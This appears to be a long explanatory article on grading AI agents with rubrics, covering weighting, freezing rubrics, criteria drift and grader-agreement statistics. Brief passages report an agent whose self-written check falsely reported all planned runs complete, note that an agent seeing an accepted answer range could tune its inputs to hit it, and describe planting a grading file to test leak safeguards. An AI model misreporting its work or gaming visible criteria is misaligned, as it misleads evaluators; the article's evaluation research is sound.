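With all-or-nothing grading, a single grading mistake can also change the whole score. When human annotators rechecked a sample of the model grader's verdicts, they disagreed with 16 of the 80 fails they checked.

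In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 software engineering tasks, task authors mark some criteria as "blockers". Failing a blocker caps the score, for example at 60%, however well the code does on the other criteria. Separate "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, are not weighted, so points from other criteria can't make up for failing one.

If the range criterion were a blocker with that cap, the memo that scored 98% would drop to 60%, while a good memo without a source note would lose only a few points. The author would still have to decide which criteria should be blockers and where to set the cap.

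### The same work under different rules

Lau and colleagues report results for GPT-5.4, their best model, under several rules:

| Rule | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Average weighted score | about 58% |
| Score above 80 | 16% of tasks |
| Score above 80 in all three runs | 13% of tasks |
| Every critical criterion met | 2% of tasks |

The strictest rule also hides differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 53% and Grok 4 about 31%, but each met every critical criterion on only 1% of tasks.

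In the table, 16% of GPT-5.4's work scored above 80, but only 2% met every critical criterion. At least 14% therefore passed while failing a critical criterion, even though bankers had reviewed those criteria to make sure that failing any one of them would make the work unacceptable to share with a client.

Part of the explanation may be that the pass mark allows for light edits, and some critical failures may be quick to fix. Bankers also miss things when they rate work without a rubric. After a separate comparison of AI outputs, many admitted they had overlooked critical checks, such as whether key spreadsheet values were formulas. A pass mark based on such ratings will be too lenient for a firm that sends work straight to clients, though it may suit one whose staff check and edit every draft.

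### Do the experts' weights matter?

Experts set weights by judgment. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics tended to give more weight to criteria that a panel thought less necessary. But according to an old argument from psychology, imperfect weights often do little harm.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares people's predictions with those of simple formulas. One study used test scores, college grades and college selectivity to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate their psychology graduate students. Adding the three measures with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Statistically fitted weights gave a correlation of 0.38 on students outside the sample used to fit them. The admissions committee's own ratings gave a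 correlation of 0.19, although only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that could be compared.

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) shows mathematically why small errors in weights reduce accuracy very little. If the measures are on a common scale, the loss of accuracy depends on the square of the error in the weight. For example, with a single measure whose best weight is 0.9, using 0.8 leaves only another 1% of the variation in the outcome unexplained.

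Different weightings of the same measures also tend to give similar totals. Dawes points out that if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is higher if X and Y tend to rise together, as the qualities of a good memo often do.

The argument holds only if the evaluator knows whether more of each measure is better or worse, and the measures are on a common scale. High scores on one measure must not tend to go with low scores on another. Each measure should also have a reasonable influence on the outcome, and Wainer advises dropping any that have very little. Dawes also requires that each measure's effect not depend on the values of the others.

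Long rubrics often give minor criteria too much influence on the score. With equal weights, a rubric with 50 formatting criteria and one valuation criterion would mostly measure formatting. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an answer that names the wrong capital of France but outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They had an AI model compare criteria two at a time and calculated weights from its choices. On six benchmarks of paired responses, scoring with these weights identified the preferred response more often than scoring with equal weights.

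Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that changing the formula helped much less. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and combined them in four ways. Accuracy at picking the better response ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one model grader and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another, and no alternative beat the simplest method with both graders. But the simplest method already used importance ratings from 1 to 5. Together, the two studies suggest that rough weights are worth having and that refining them adds little.

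A weighted sum is valid only if each criterion's effect on quality is independent of the others, and a critical criterion breaks that condition. For example, a sensitivity table is useful if the memo's central value is sound, but nearly worthless if it shows variations around an unsound value of $610 million. A weighted sum adds the same 3 points for the table in both cases. No choice of weights can change this, so the rubric's author needs a separate rule, such as a cap or a gate.

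Dawes also defended formulas as a way to choose the best of a group, such as applicants for a fixed number of places. Ranking AI models is a similar problem, so equal or roughly tiered weights may work well enough there. The argument gives much less support to using them to decide whether a single memo can go to a client.

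## What freezing a rubric fixes, and what it costs

An evaluator who can change a weight, a cap or a pass mark after grading can also change which agent comes first. Suppose two agents write the valuation memo. One memo meets every criterion except the sensitivity table and earns 21 of the 24 points, or 88%. The other includes the table but gives no source for its discount rate, so it earns 19 points, or 79%. If the rubric's author then raises the table's weight from 3 to 8, the first memo drops to 72% and the second rises to 83%.

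Freezing the rubric before the graded runs removes doubt about whether its author chose the weights to favor a particular AI. If the author sets a weight of 8 after seeing the runs, the weight might be sensible, but nobody outside the project can tell whether the author was thinking of what managers need or of which AI would win, and the author may not be sure either.

Freezing a rubric also keeps scores comparable over time. Suppose the rubric's author tests one model in March and its successor in June, and in between adds a criterion about pension liabilities with a weight of 5. A memo that met the five original criteria and ignored pensions would score 100% in March and 83% in June. Anyone comparing the two scores would think the newer model was worse.

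### What has to stay fixed

The criteria and weights are only part of what produces a score.

| Part | For the valuation memo | Why it has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | the exact wording, such as "between $420 million and $480 million" | a slightly wider range turns a fail at $485 million into a pass |
| Weights and pass rules | the 10 points for the range, any cap, the pass mark | a new weight can reverse the order of two agents |
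| Reference notes | the banker's notes on how they reached the range and which alternatives to accept | the same wording becomes stricter or more lenient |
| Grader model | the exact model and its settings | another model may be harsher on everything |
| Grader instructions | the prompt, the files the grader opens, how often it grades and how the verdicts combine | borderline verdicts change |
| Version | a number and date for the whole package | without them, nobody knows which scores belong together |

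*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of follow-up science papers, shows how much a pass rule can matter. Lee and colleagues required a paper to pass every item on their integrity rubric. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. Under a looser rule they also reported, which required 90% of the items, each model passed on 9. An evaluator who picked the rule after seeing the results could report either a lead for GPT-5.6 Sol or a tie. Lee and colleagues also had to settle smaller matters, such as how to combine repeated verdicts. Their grader judges each paper four times, and an item passes only if it passes at least three times.

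The choice of grader model can matter even more. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial AI service for scientists. Three AI judges graded the same 1,602 runs with the same rubric, which has eight general dimensions instead of criteria written for each task. The strictest judge marked 22.2% of the runs as fully successful, and the most lenient marked 48.9%. Changing judges between two rounds of testing could therefore double the success rate even if the work stayed the same. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, except at the top. Two ranked Claude Opus 5 first, while the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models tested, ranked itself first.

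Brueckner and colleagues label their rubric version 1.0, date it August 7, 2026, and publish the judges' full instructions, so another team could apply the same standard. But their runs began on August 6, so the date alone doesn't show that the rubric was finished before all of them.

A frozen rubric gives comparable scores only if the task also stays the same. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) had agents do eight jobs at a reconstructed pharmaceutical company. They varied only the files the agents received, keeping the requests, the 72 criteria and the grader fixed. Agents met 68.0% of the criteria when they could see everything the employee in that job could see, often hundreds of files, and 76.7% when an expert had picked out the relevant files, typically about nine. Two experts selected files separately, and swapping one's selection for the other's changed the pass rate on a task by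 an average of 6.6 percentage points, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. To keep the files constant, Hua and Lian record each file's checksum, a code computed from its contents, and compare it before every run.

### Criteria drift

People often don't know what they want before they see the work, though freezing a rubric assumes they do. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are, even though they need criteria to grade. The researchers call the resulting changes "criteria drift".

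In one study, nine people who had built products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. The standard task was to judge how well GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose or write criteria and give outputs a thumbs up or down, and they thought aloud as they worked.

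Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept a hashtag such as #Nike while others listed plain "Nike", and realised that the rule against hashtags didn't settle whether the second was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," they said. One person twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't believe in, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

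Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. They also doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. A new model would produce different outputs and could make the criteria drift further. They compare this to how teachers often revise a rubric as they discover common mistakes and then regrade the earlier work.

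The participants were new to the task and had less than an hour, so they probably drifted more than a professional would. A banker who has spent five hours producing a valuation has already run into many of the ambiguities that these participants found by grading. But experience doesn't remove the problem, since the *BankerToolBench* bankers also kept finding flaws that their shorter lists had missed.

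Drift can also lower a standard. Two participants began by rejecting any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that the original rule was too fussy, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Freezing a rubric should stop graders from relaxing a rule because they have got used to mistakes, but it also stops them from correcting a rule that is too fussy.

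### Learning from the outputs or being led by them

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues studied this ambiguity more closely in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026). They asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria for three requests in their own field, such as dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease. Each expert wrote criteria from the request alone, then read three AI responses and added or revised criteria. Ten people who had used dietitians or maths tutors did the same, as did five AI models.

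Some of the criteria that experts added later corrected faults in the responses. After one response about weight loss recommended diets that the researchers describe as potentially harmful, a dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling. Another dietitian, annoyed by a vague phrase, required responses to call added sugar "high" instead of "likely high" once it passed 20% of the recommended daily amount.

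Other criteria described features the responses happened to contain. After one response opened by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, an expert required every response to give its verdict right away. Before reading any responses, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the advice was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. They wrote fewer criteria about asking the user follow-up questions (0.6 after reading, compared with 2.6 before) and about tailoring advice to the person (1.0, compared with 2.2).

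The criteria from the experts, the other participants and the AI models also became more alike after they all read the same responses. Szymanski and colleagues ask, but don't settle, how much of this is real drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. They also didn't test whether either set of criteria led to better grading.

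One recommended approach is for experts to write the criteria before they see any outputs, so that the criteria start from professional standards. If there is time, they then go through some outputs slowly, marking errors and omissions instead of giving quick overall scores.

One way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to show the new criterion to a second expert who hasn't seen the outputs. Suppose a banker notices that an agent's memo ignores the manufacturer's pension liabilities, and adds a criterion about them. Another banker would probably agree with the criterion, because the liabilities affect the price no matter who writes the memo. If the first banker had instead required a shaded summary box after liking one in an agent's memo, the second would be more likely to ask why.

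### When to write the criteria

The scientists who contributed to *Into the Unknown* set their conditions before seeing any of the AI papers. An AI agent turned the conditions into task instructions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits in all.

Some edits made vague conditions precise. One draft asked for an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the final version required at least four. Other edits removed unnecessary restrictions. One draft required the agent to base its method on a narrow branch of machine-learning research, and the scientist widened this to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. The scientists could make both changes by thinking about the project, without seeing an agent's attempt.

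Lee and colleagues then tested how well these early conditions predicted the scientists' later opinions. They gave each scientist three unlabeled AI papers on their own project, in random order, and asked three questions. They split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and, if so, whether the AI grader had reached the same verdict as the scientist.

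| Question | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Same verdict, among those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal of the project? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would you raise as a reviewer? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is the paper near your original in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Together, the last two columns show that the rubric and grader reproduced all 41 criticisms about the goal, 104 of the 133 reviewer criticisms (78%), and 35 of the 73 about quality and impact (48%). The results for the first two questions are encouraging for anyone who wants to freeze a rubric early, because these scientists mostly knew in advance what they would object to.

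The last result is much weaker. Some of the missing criticisms were about qualities that are hard to put in a criterion, such as whether a paper told a story. In other cases the rubric had a relevant item, but the grader still missed the problem. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. Two items covered this, but the grader passed the paper on both because it compared its method with several others.

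The comparison starts from what the scientists said, so it can't reveal cases in which a paper failed the rubric for something no scientist minded. The scientists also set the conditions they judged against, so another expert in the field might have agreed less.

Hua and Lian let their criteria change somewhat before freezing them. They drafted the criteria from real events at the company, and experts with at least ten years of experience reviewed them. The team then ran agents on the tasks a few times. Experts read the results without knowing which model had produced them, and the team refined the criteria. The team left these exploratory runs out of the results, and fixed the rubrics, the grader's reference notes and the grader's settings before starting the 192 runs that counted.

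This procedure addresses much of the objection from criteria drift, because experts see real work before they settle on the criteria. Hiding the models' names makes it harder to favour one, and excluding the exploratory runs from scoring means that no agent is graded on work that shaped the criteria. Two other reviewers, who had seen no outputs, checked that the employee's files contained enough evidence for each criterion and found one real gap, which the team repaired. But a few runs show only the mistakes that current models made in them, so the criteria may still miss what later models get wrong.

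In *BankerToolBench*, the banker wrote the criteria after doing the task and seeing one AI attempt. The criteria may therefore penalize that model's habits but not another model's. Showing the experts attempts from several models would spread this effect more evenly, but it would take more of their time.

Developers can also learn a rubric from examples if they already know which attempts succeeded. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had an AI model revise a rubric repeatedly until its verdicts matched known outcomes more closely. They then froze it and applied it to new tasks. On simulated customer-service tasks, the learned rubric wrongly passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a generic rubric. The difference came from three attempts, so it may not hold on a larger set. The method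 also needs a reliable record of success, which a valuation memo lacks.

### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric used as a training reward has a further problem, because the model changes in response to it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed list can't anticipate everything the model will start doing. In their example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and a criterion rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that mentions this gets full marks even if it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility, and it gets nothing extra for usefully pointing out that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

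Their method adds criteria as training goes on:

1. For each question, the model in training writes several responses, and a comparison model writes several more. The comparison model is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
2. Another AI model compares the responses in pairs, usually eight pairs per question. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
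3. After duplicates are gone, about eight new criteria join the ones that people wrote.
4. A grader scores the responses on the combined list, and the training step uses those scores.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose that the true value of a response is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, but the rubric contains only some of them. Let g be the training update that the full list would produce and g′ the update from the incomplete rubric. Then

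‖g − g′‖ ≤ S × Σ|w|

where the sum runs over the weights of the missing criteria, and S measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. The less weight is missing, the closer the update must be to the right one. The argument assumes that the new criteria belong on the true list and have the right weights. A criterion that an AI model invents from an accidental difference between two responses could make the update worse.

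The researchers tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The table shows results for training on fixed, human-written rubrics and for the version of the method that used the previous step's model for comparison.

| Test | Fixed rubrics | Criteria added during training |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general instructions), win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
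| Arena-Hard (difficult requests), win rate | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), accuracy | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| Human-written rubrics for general questions, score | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Human-written rubrics for expert questions, score | 39.2 | 41.5 |

The added criteria helped on every test, though most of the gains were small. The largest, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 when adjusted for response length. Adding the same general criteria to every question did worse than the fixed rubrics on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 44.4%, so more criteria alone don't explain the improvement.

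Rezaei and colleagues measured progress on held-out questions with fixed, human-written rubrics that contained none of the criteria added during training. If these rubrics had also changed, the researchers couldn't have told whether a change in score came from the model or the rubric. Their results support changing the rubrics used in training but give no reason to change those used for evaluation.

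### Correcting a frozen rubric

Sooner or later someone finds a mistake in a frozen rubric, such as the contradictory criteria about QVC's debt. Contradictory criteria may do little harm to a ranking by percentage score, but they make every model fail under all-or-nothing grading. A range of accepted answers that is too narrow is worse for a ranking, because it penalises only the agents whose sound assumptions lead outside it.

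The evaluator can correct such a mistake fairly by issuing a new version of the rubric, explaining the change and regrading every system. Suppose a banker finds that the manufacturer's accounts support a value as low as $410 million. Version 1.1 would lower the minimum from $420 million to $410 million and cite the relevant accounts. A memo that estimated $415 million and met the other criteria would rise from 58% to 100%. The evaluator must also regrade the other agents' memos, including those from models tested months earlier, because some of their estimates may also fall between the old and new minimums.

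The reason for a correction should make sense to someone who doesn't know which agents would gain. Errors are often found because a developer complains about a low score. The complaint may be right, but developers have little incentive to report mistakes that help them. A reviewer who sees the disputed criterion and the evidence, without the agents' names or scores, can judge it on its merits. Once the evaluator accepts a correction, similar criteria in other tasks are also worth checking, as the *APEX-Agents* team did when it applied its fixes across the whole set.

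Regrading usually takes much less time and money than running the agents again. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took about 1,943 hours to write their papers and the grader took about 63 hours to assess them. Brueckner and colleagues spent $3,649 on the runs and $997 on judging. Evaluators can regrade only work they have kept. Hua and Lian store each run's settings, the agent's actions, the files before and after, the finished work and the verdict on every criterion. Brueckner and colleagues locked the agents' files during judging and verified afterwards that the judges had changed nothing.

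Some rubric changes do more than correct mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest that scientists' later criticisms could become new rubric items as agents improve and new failures appear. This is a good way to keep a benchmark useful, but it changes what the score measures. Evaluators could report scores on both versions for a while so that readers can tell model progress from rubric changes. Scores can also shift when evaluators replace a grader model that its company is withdrawing. Grading a sample of old work with both graders, while both are available, would show the size of the shift.

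### Should the agent see the criteria?

Hua and Lian, like the *BankerToolBench* team, keep their rubrics hidden from the agents. To test their safeguards, they planted a renamed grading file among the files an agent would receive, and their checks detected it before any run began.

Telling agents the conditions in advance makes their failures easier to interpret. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had every condition in their instructions, so they knew what they had to deliver, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a log for each training run. Yet 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records, and only one, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete. In 90 submissions, the paper didn't match its own code.

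In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that the work was complete, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent had the full list of requirements but never checked its work against it.

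Disclosing the conditions works well here because most of them are hard to meet without doing the research. It would work badly for the memo's most important criterion, because an agent that knows the accepted range is $420 million to $480 million can choose a discount rate that produces $450 million. Criteria about what the memo includes are also easy to satisfy once the agent has seen them, since adding a sensitivity table takes far less skill than recognising that the manager needs one.

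An evaluator can tell the agent what the work must include without revealing the expected answer. For example, the instructions could ask the agent to estimate the manufacturer's value, show the source of the discount rate and include a sensitivity table, while only the grader sees the range of acceptable estimates. This suits a firm that would give its own staff the same instructions. A firm that wants to know whether an agent can work from a two-line email should disclose fewer requirements.

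Whether agents see the rubric also affects how it can be corrected later. If they never saw it, changing a criterion doesn't affect the work they have already done, and the evaluator only has to regrade it. If they worked from the old wording, the evaluator may have to run them again. For example, an agent told to show values at three discount rates can't fairly lose points because version 1.1 asks for five.

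Hidden rubrics are also harder to trust, because outsiders can't inspect the standard behind a score. Publishing the rubric after the first results would solve this, but later models could then learn the criteria from the published text. Brueckner and colleagues publish their general grading instructions and keep the users' requests private, so readers can see what the judges looked for but can't rerun the tasks to check the scores.

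## How agreement between graders is measured

Two graders can apply the same frozen rubric and still reach different verdicts. The simplest measure of how closely they match is percent agreement, the share of verdicts on which they agree. Suppose two bankers independently grade 40 AI-written memos about the manufacturer with the five-criterion rubric, giving 200 verdicts each:

| | Second banker passes | Second banker fails |
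|---|---|---|
| First banker passes | 88 | 12 |
| First banker fails | 12 | 88 |

They agree on 176 of the 200 verdicts, or 88%. But each banker passes half the criteria, so they would match about half the time even if they both flipped coins. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

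Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so κ = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Now suppose a better agent writes 40 new memos, and the same bankers grade them:

| | Second banker passes | Second banker fails |
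|---|---|---|
| First banker passes | 172 | 12 |
| First banker fails | 12 | 4 |

They still agree on 176 verdicts, or 88%. But each banker now passes 92% of the criteria, so chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08², or about 0.853. Kappa falls to (0.88 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18.

### Why the two figures differ

Two bankers who each passed 92% of the work at random would agree on 85% of verdicts. These bankers agreed only about three percentage points more often, out of a possible 15. When an agent improves, more of its work passes and chance agreement rises, so its graders can look much worse on measures that correct for chance.

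The low kappa does reflect a real problem. Each banker failed 16 criteria, but they agreed on only four of those failures. A developer who asked both for a list of faults would get two very different lists. Calculating agreement separately for passes and fails shows this difference. Agreement on fails is twice the number of joint fails, divided by that doubled number plus the total number of disagreements. Agreement on passes is calculated the same way, using joint passes. In the second table, agreement is 93% on passes and 25% on fails. In the first, it is 88% on both.

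Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe a real case with almost the same figures in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit to breed. They agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that the number of dogs both vets accepted was about the same as the number both rejected. Agreement stayed at 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77. In the real data, only one dog was rejected by both vets, so the kappa estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.38.

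Evaluators should report percent agreement, kappa and the pass rate together. The bankers' disagreements affect total scores equally in both tables, since the number of mismatches is the same, but they make fault-finding far less reliable in the second. The pass rate lets a reader see whether a low kappa comes from frequent disagreement or from a shortage of failures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement beside kappa for this reason. In *AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI financial agents, one set of labels had 94% agreement but a kappa of only 0.49, because chance agreement was already 89%.

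Oddly, kappa can also be higher when two graders differ more in harshness. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare pairs of graders who agree on 60 of 100 items. If one grader passes 60 items and the other passes 70, kappa is 0.13. If the second grader is much harsher and passes only 30, kappa is 0.26. The difference in harshness lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa.

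Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to kappa. One, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus 1, which gives 0.76 for both of the bankers' tables. It avoids the sudden drop but adds no information to percent agreement. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using such figures to help interpret kappa, not to replace it. They also warn that labels for ranges of kappa, such as "fair" or "good", are somewhat arbitrary.

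Pooling different criteria can hide disagreement too. Suppose the second table shows verdicts on easy criteria, and the bankers also give 200 verdicts on hard criteria, with the numbers of joint passes and joint fails swapped. Kappa is 0.18 for each group but 0.76 for all 400 verdicts. The pooled figure is higher because both bankers know which criteria are usually met, even though they rarely agree on the exceptions. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare workflows, avoids this by calculating kappa for each criterion and then averaging. This method needs many verdicts per criterion, and kappa is undefined for any criterion on which both graders pass everything.

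### Measures for scales, panels and total scores

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists nine common measures of how well model graders match human experts. The right measure depends on what the graders produce. Plain kappa suits two graders and yes-no criteria.

On an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 for clarity, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily:

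weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The usual quadratic version of weighted kappa squares the gap between two graders' scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a disagreement of 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Rao and Callison-Burch use it for ordered scales and plain kappa for yes-no criteria. They caution against comparing weighted and plain kappa values directly.

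Krippendorff's alpha, like weighted kappa, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of graders and allows some verdicts to be missing. A firm could use it if its five bankers each graded a different selection of memos. Alpha can't correct for the reason verdicts are missing, though. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a model grade 210 short science answers and got unusable output for 30 of them, all from three of the 15 questions. Agreement on the remaining answers is weak evidence of agreement on those three questions.

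For total scores, evaluators can use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. If the true scores of a set of memos have a standard deviation of 10 points and the grading errors have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.80. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies this measure to repeated scores from two model graders and attributes between 23% and 42% of the variation to measurement error.

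This correlation has two versions. The absolute version counts a grader's consistent harshness as error, and the consistency version doesn't. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on model ratings, makes the same distinction between errors that change the order of responses and those that move every score up or down. Suppose one of two bankers scores every memo 12 points lower than the other. They rank the memos identically, but if the pass mark is 80, a memo that passes with 85 from one banker fails with 73 from the other, so a firm with a pass mark should use the absolute version.

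The intraclass correlation also depends on which memos the bankers grade. If true scores vary by only 5 points instead of 10, it drops from 0.80 to 0.50, even though the grading error is the same. Zhu found a similar problem with KR-20, a statistic that measures whether the yes-no items on a checklist tend to correlate. KR-20 was 0.52 both for the model grader's verdicts and for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the grader's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Reliability figures like these should be reported with the spread of the scores.

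Macro-F1 is often more useful than percent agreement for comparing a model grader with a human whose verdicts serve as the standard. In the second table, a model that passed everything would match the first banker 92% of the time, more than the second banker's 88%, without finding any faults. F1 for fails combines the share of the human's fails that the model also fails with the share of the model's fails that the human also fails. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for fails and the F1 for passes. With two categories, these two F1 values are the same as the separate agreement rates for fails and passes. Macro-F1 is 59% for the second banker and 48% for the model that passes everything.

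Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) report both kappa and macro-F1 for the graders in *SWE Atlas*, a set of software engineering tasks. Dücker and colleagues report F1 only for unmet criteria, because they are mainly concerned with missed faults. They note that a grader that marks every criterion as unmet would score 0.504 on their banking data and 0.747 on another dataset with more unmet criteria, so F1 values from different datasets aren't directly comparable. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for averaging the share of true passes and the share of true fails that a grader gets right, because that average doesn't depend on how common passes and fails are.

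Evaluators who only want to know which agent is best can compare the graders' rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Graders who often disagree about criteria can still rank the agents the same way, because random disagreements average out and a harsh grader is usually harsh on every agent. The two model graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested put three research systems in the same order, even though their kappa was only 0.53. But three systems have only six possible orders, so two random rankings would match one time in six.

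### From verdicts to total scores

Disagreements between graders, like one grader's mistakes, tend to average out on a long rubric. If the criteria have equal weights and the disagreements are independent and equally likely to go either way, the gap between two graders' totals has a standard deviation, in points, of

100 × √(d / n)

where d is the share of criteria on which they disagree and n is the number of criteria. With d = 0.12, the totals typically differ by about 3 points on a rubric with 150 criteria and about 17 points on one with four. On the short rubric, scores move in steps of 25 points. The graders agree on all four criteria about 60% of the time, and the rest of the time their totals usually differ by at least 25 points.

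A rubric with unequal weights is as noisy as a shorter one with equal weights. Its effective number of criteria, which replaces n, is (Σw)² / Σw². The memo's weights of 10, 5, 5, 3 and 1 give 24² / 160 = 3.6, so its five criteria are as noisy as 3.6 equally weighted ones, and the typical gap is about 18 points.

A longer rubric doesn't bring graders' totals closer together if their disagreements all go in the same direction. Suppose the second banker is stricter about what counts as a source or a clear explanation, and fails the work on 12% of all criteria where the first banker passes it, while the reverse never happens. The second banker's totals will then be 12 points lower on average, whether the rubric has four criteria or 150. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe a "bias index" that detects this. It is the difference between the numbers of disagreements in each direction, divided by the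 number of pairs of verdicts. When all criteria have equal weight, the index equals the average gap between the graders' totals.

Disagreements also tend to cluster, as mistakes do, because criteria applied to one memo share the same request, files and text. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula from survey research for the effect of clustering. It multiplies the variance by

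1 + ρ(n − 1)

where ρ is the average correlation between results in the same cluster. Even a correlation of 0.05 has a large effect on a long rubric:

| Criteria | Typical gap, independent disagreements | Typical gap, correlation of 0.05 | Average gap, all one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 points | 19 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 13 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 5 points | 9 points | 12 points |
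| 150 | 3 points | 8 points | 12 points |

With this correlation, the typical gap can't fall below about 8 points, however many criteria the author adds.

### Error bars that allow for clustering

Agreement figures are also less certain than they look because verdicts are clustered within tasks. Suppose two bankers grade one deliverable from each of 20 tasks, with 150 criteria per task, and agree on 88% of the 3,000 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. If matches and mismatches have a correlation of 0.05 within each task, the margin is about 3.4 points, the same as for about 355 independent verdicts.

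Evaluators can allow for this without estimating the correlation, by resampling whole tasks:

1. Draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the verdicts for each drawn task, and calculate percent agreement or kappa.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

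If the bankers agree much more on some tasks than on others, the results will vary widely from draw to draw and the interval will be wide. Drawing individual verdicts would break up the clusters and hide this variation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can resample whole clusters. Hua and Lian resampled their tasks 10,000 times to put intervals around their agents' pass rates, and the method works equally well for agreement.

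Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that does the same job for an average score. It starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds

(1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where n is the total number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every pair of different scores from the same cluster, counted in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

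Accounting for clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of models' research ideas, resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

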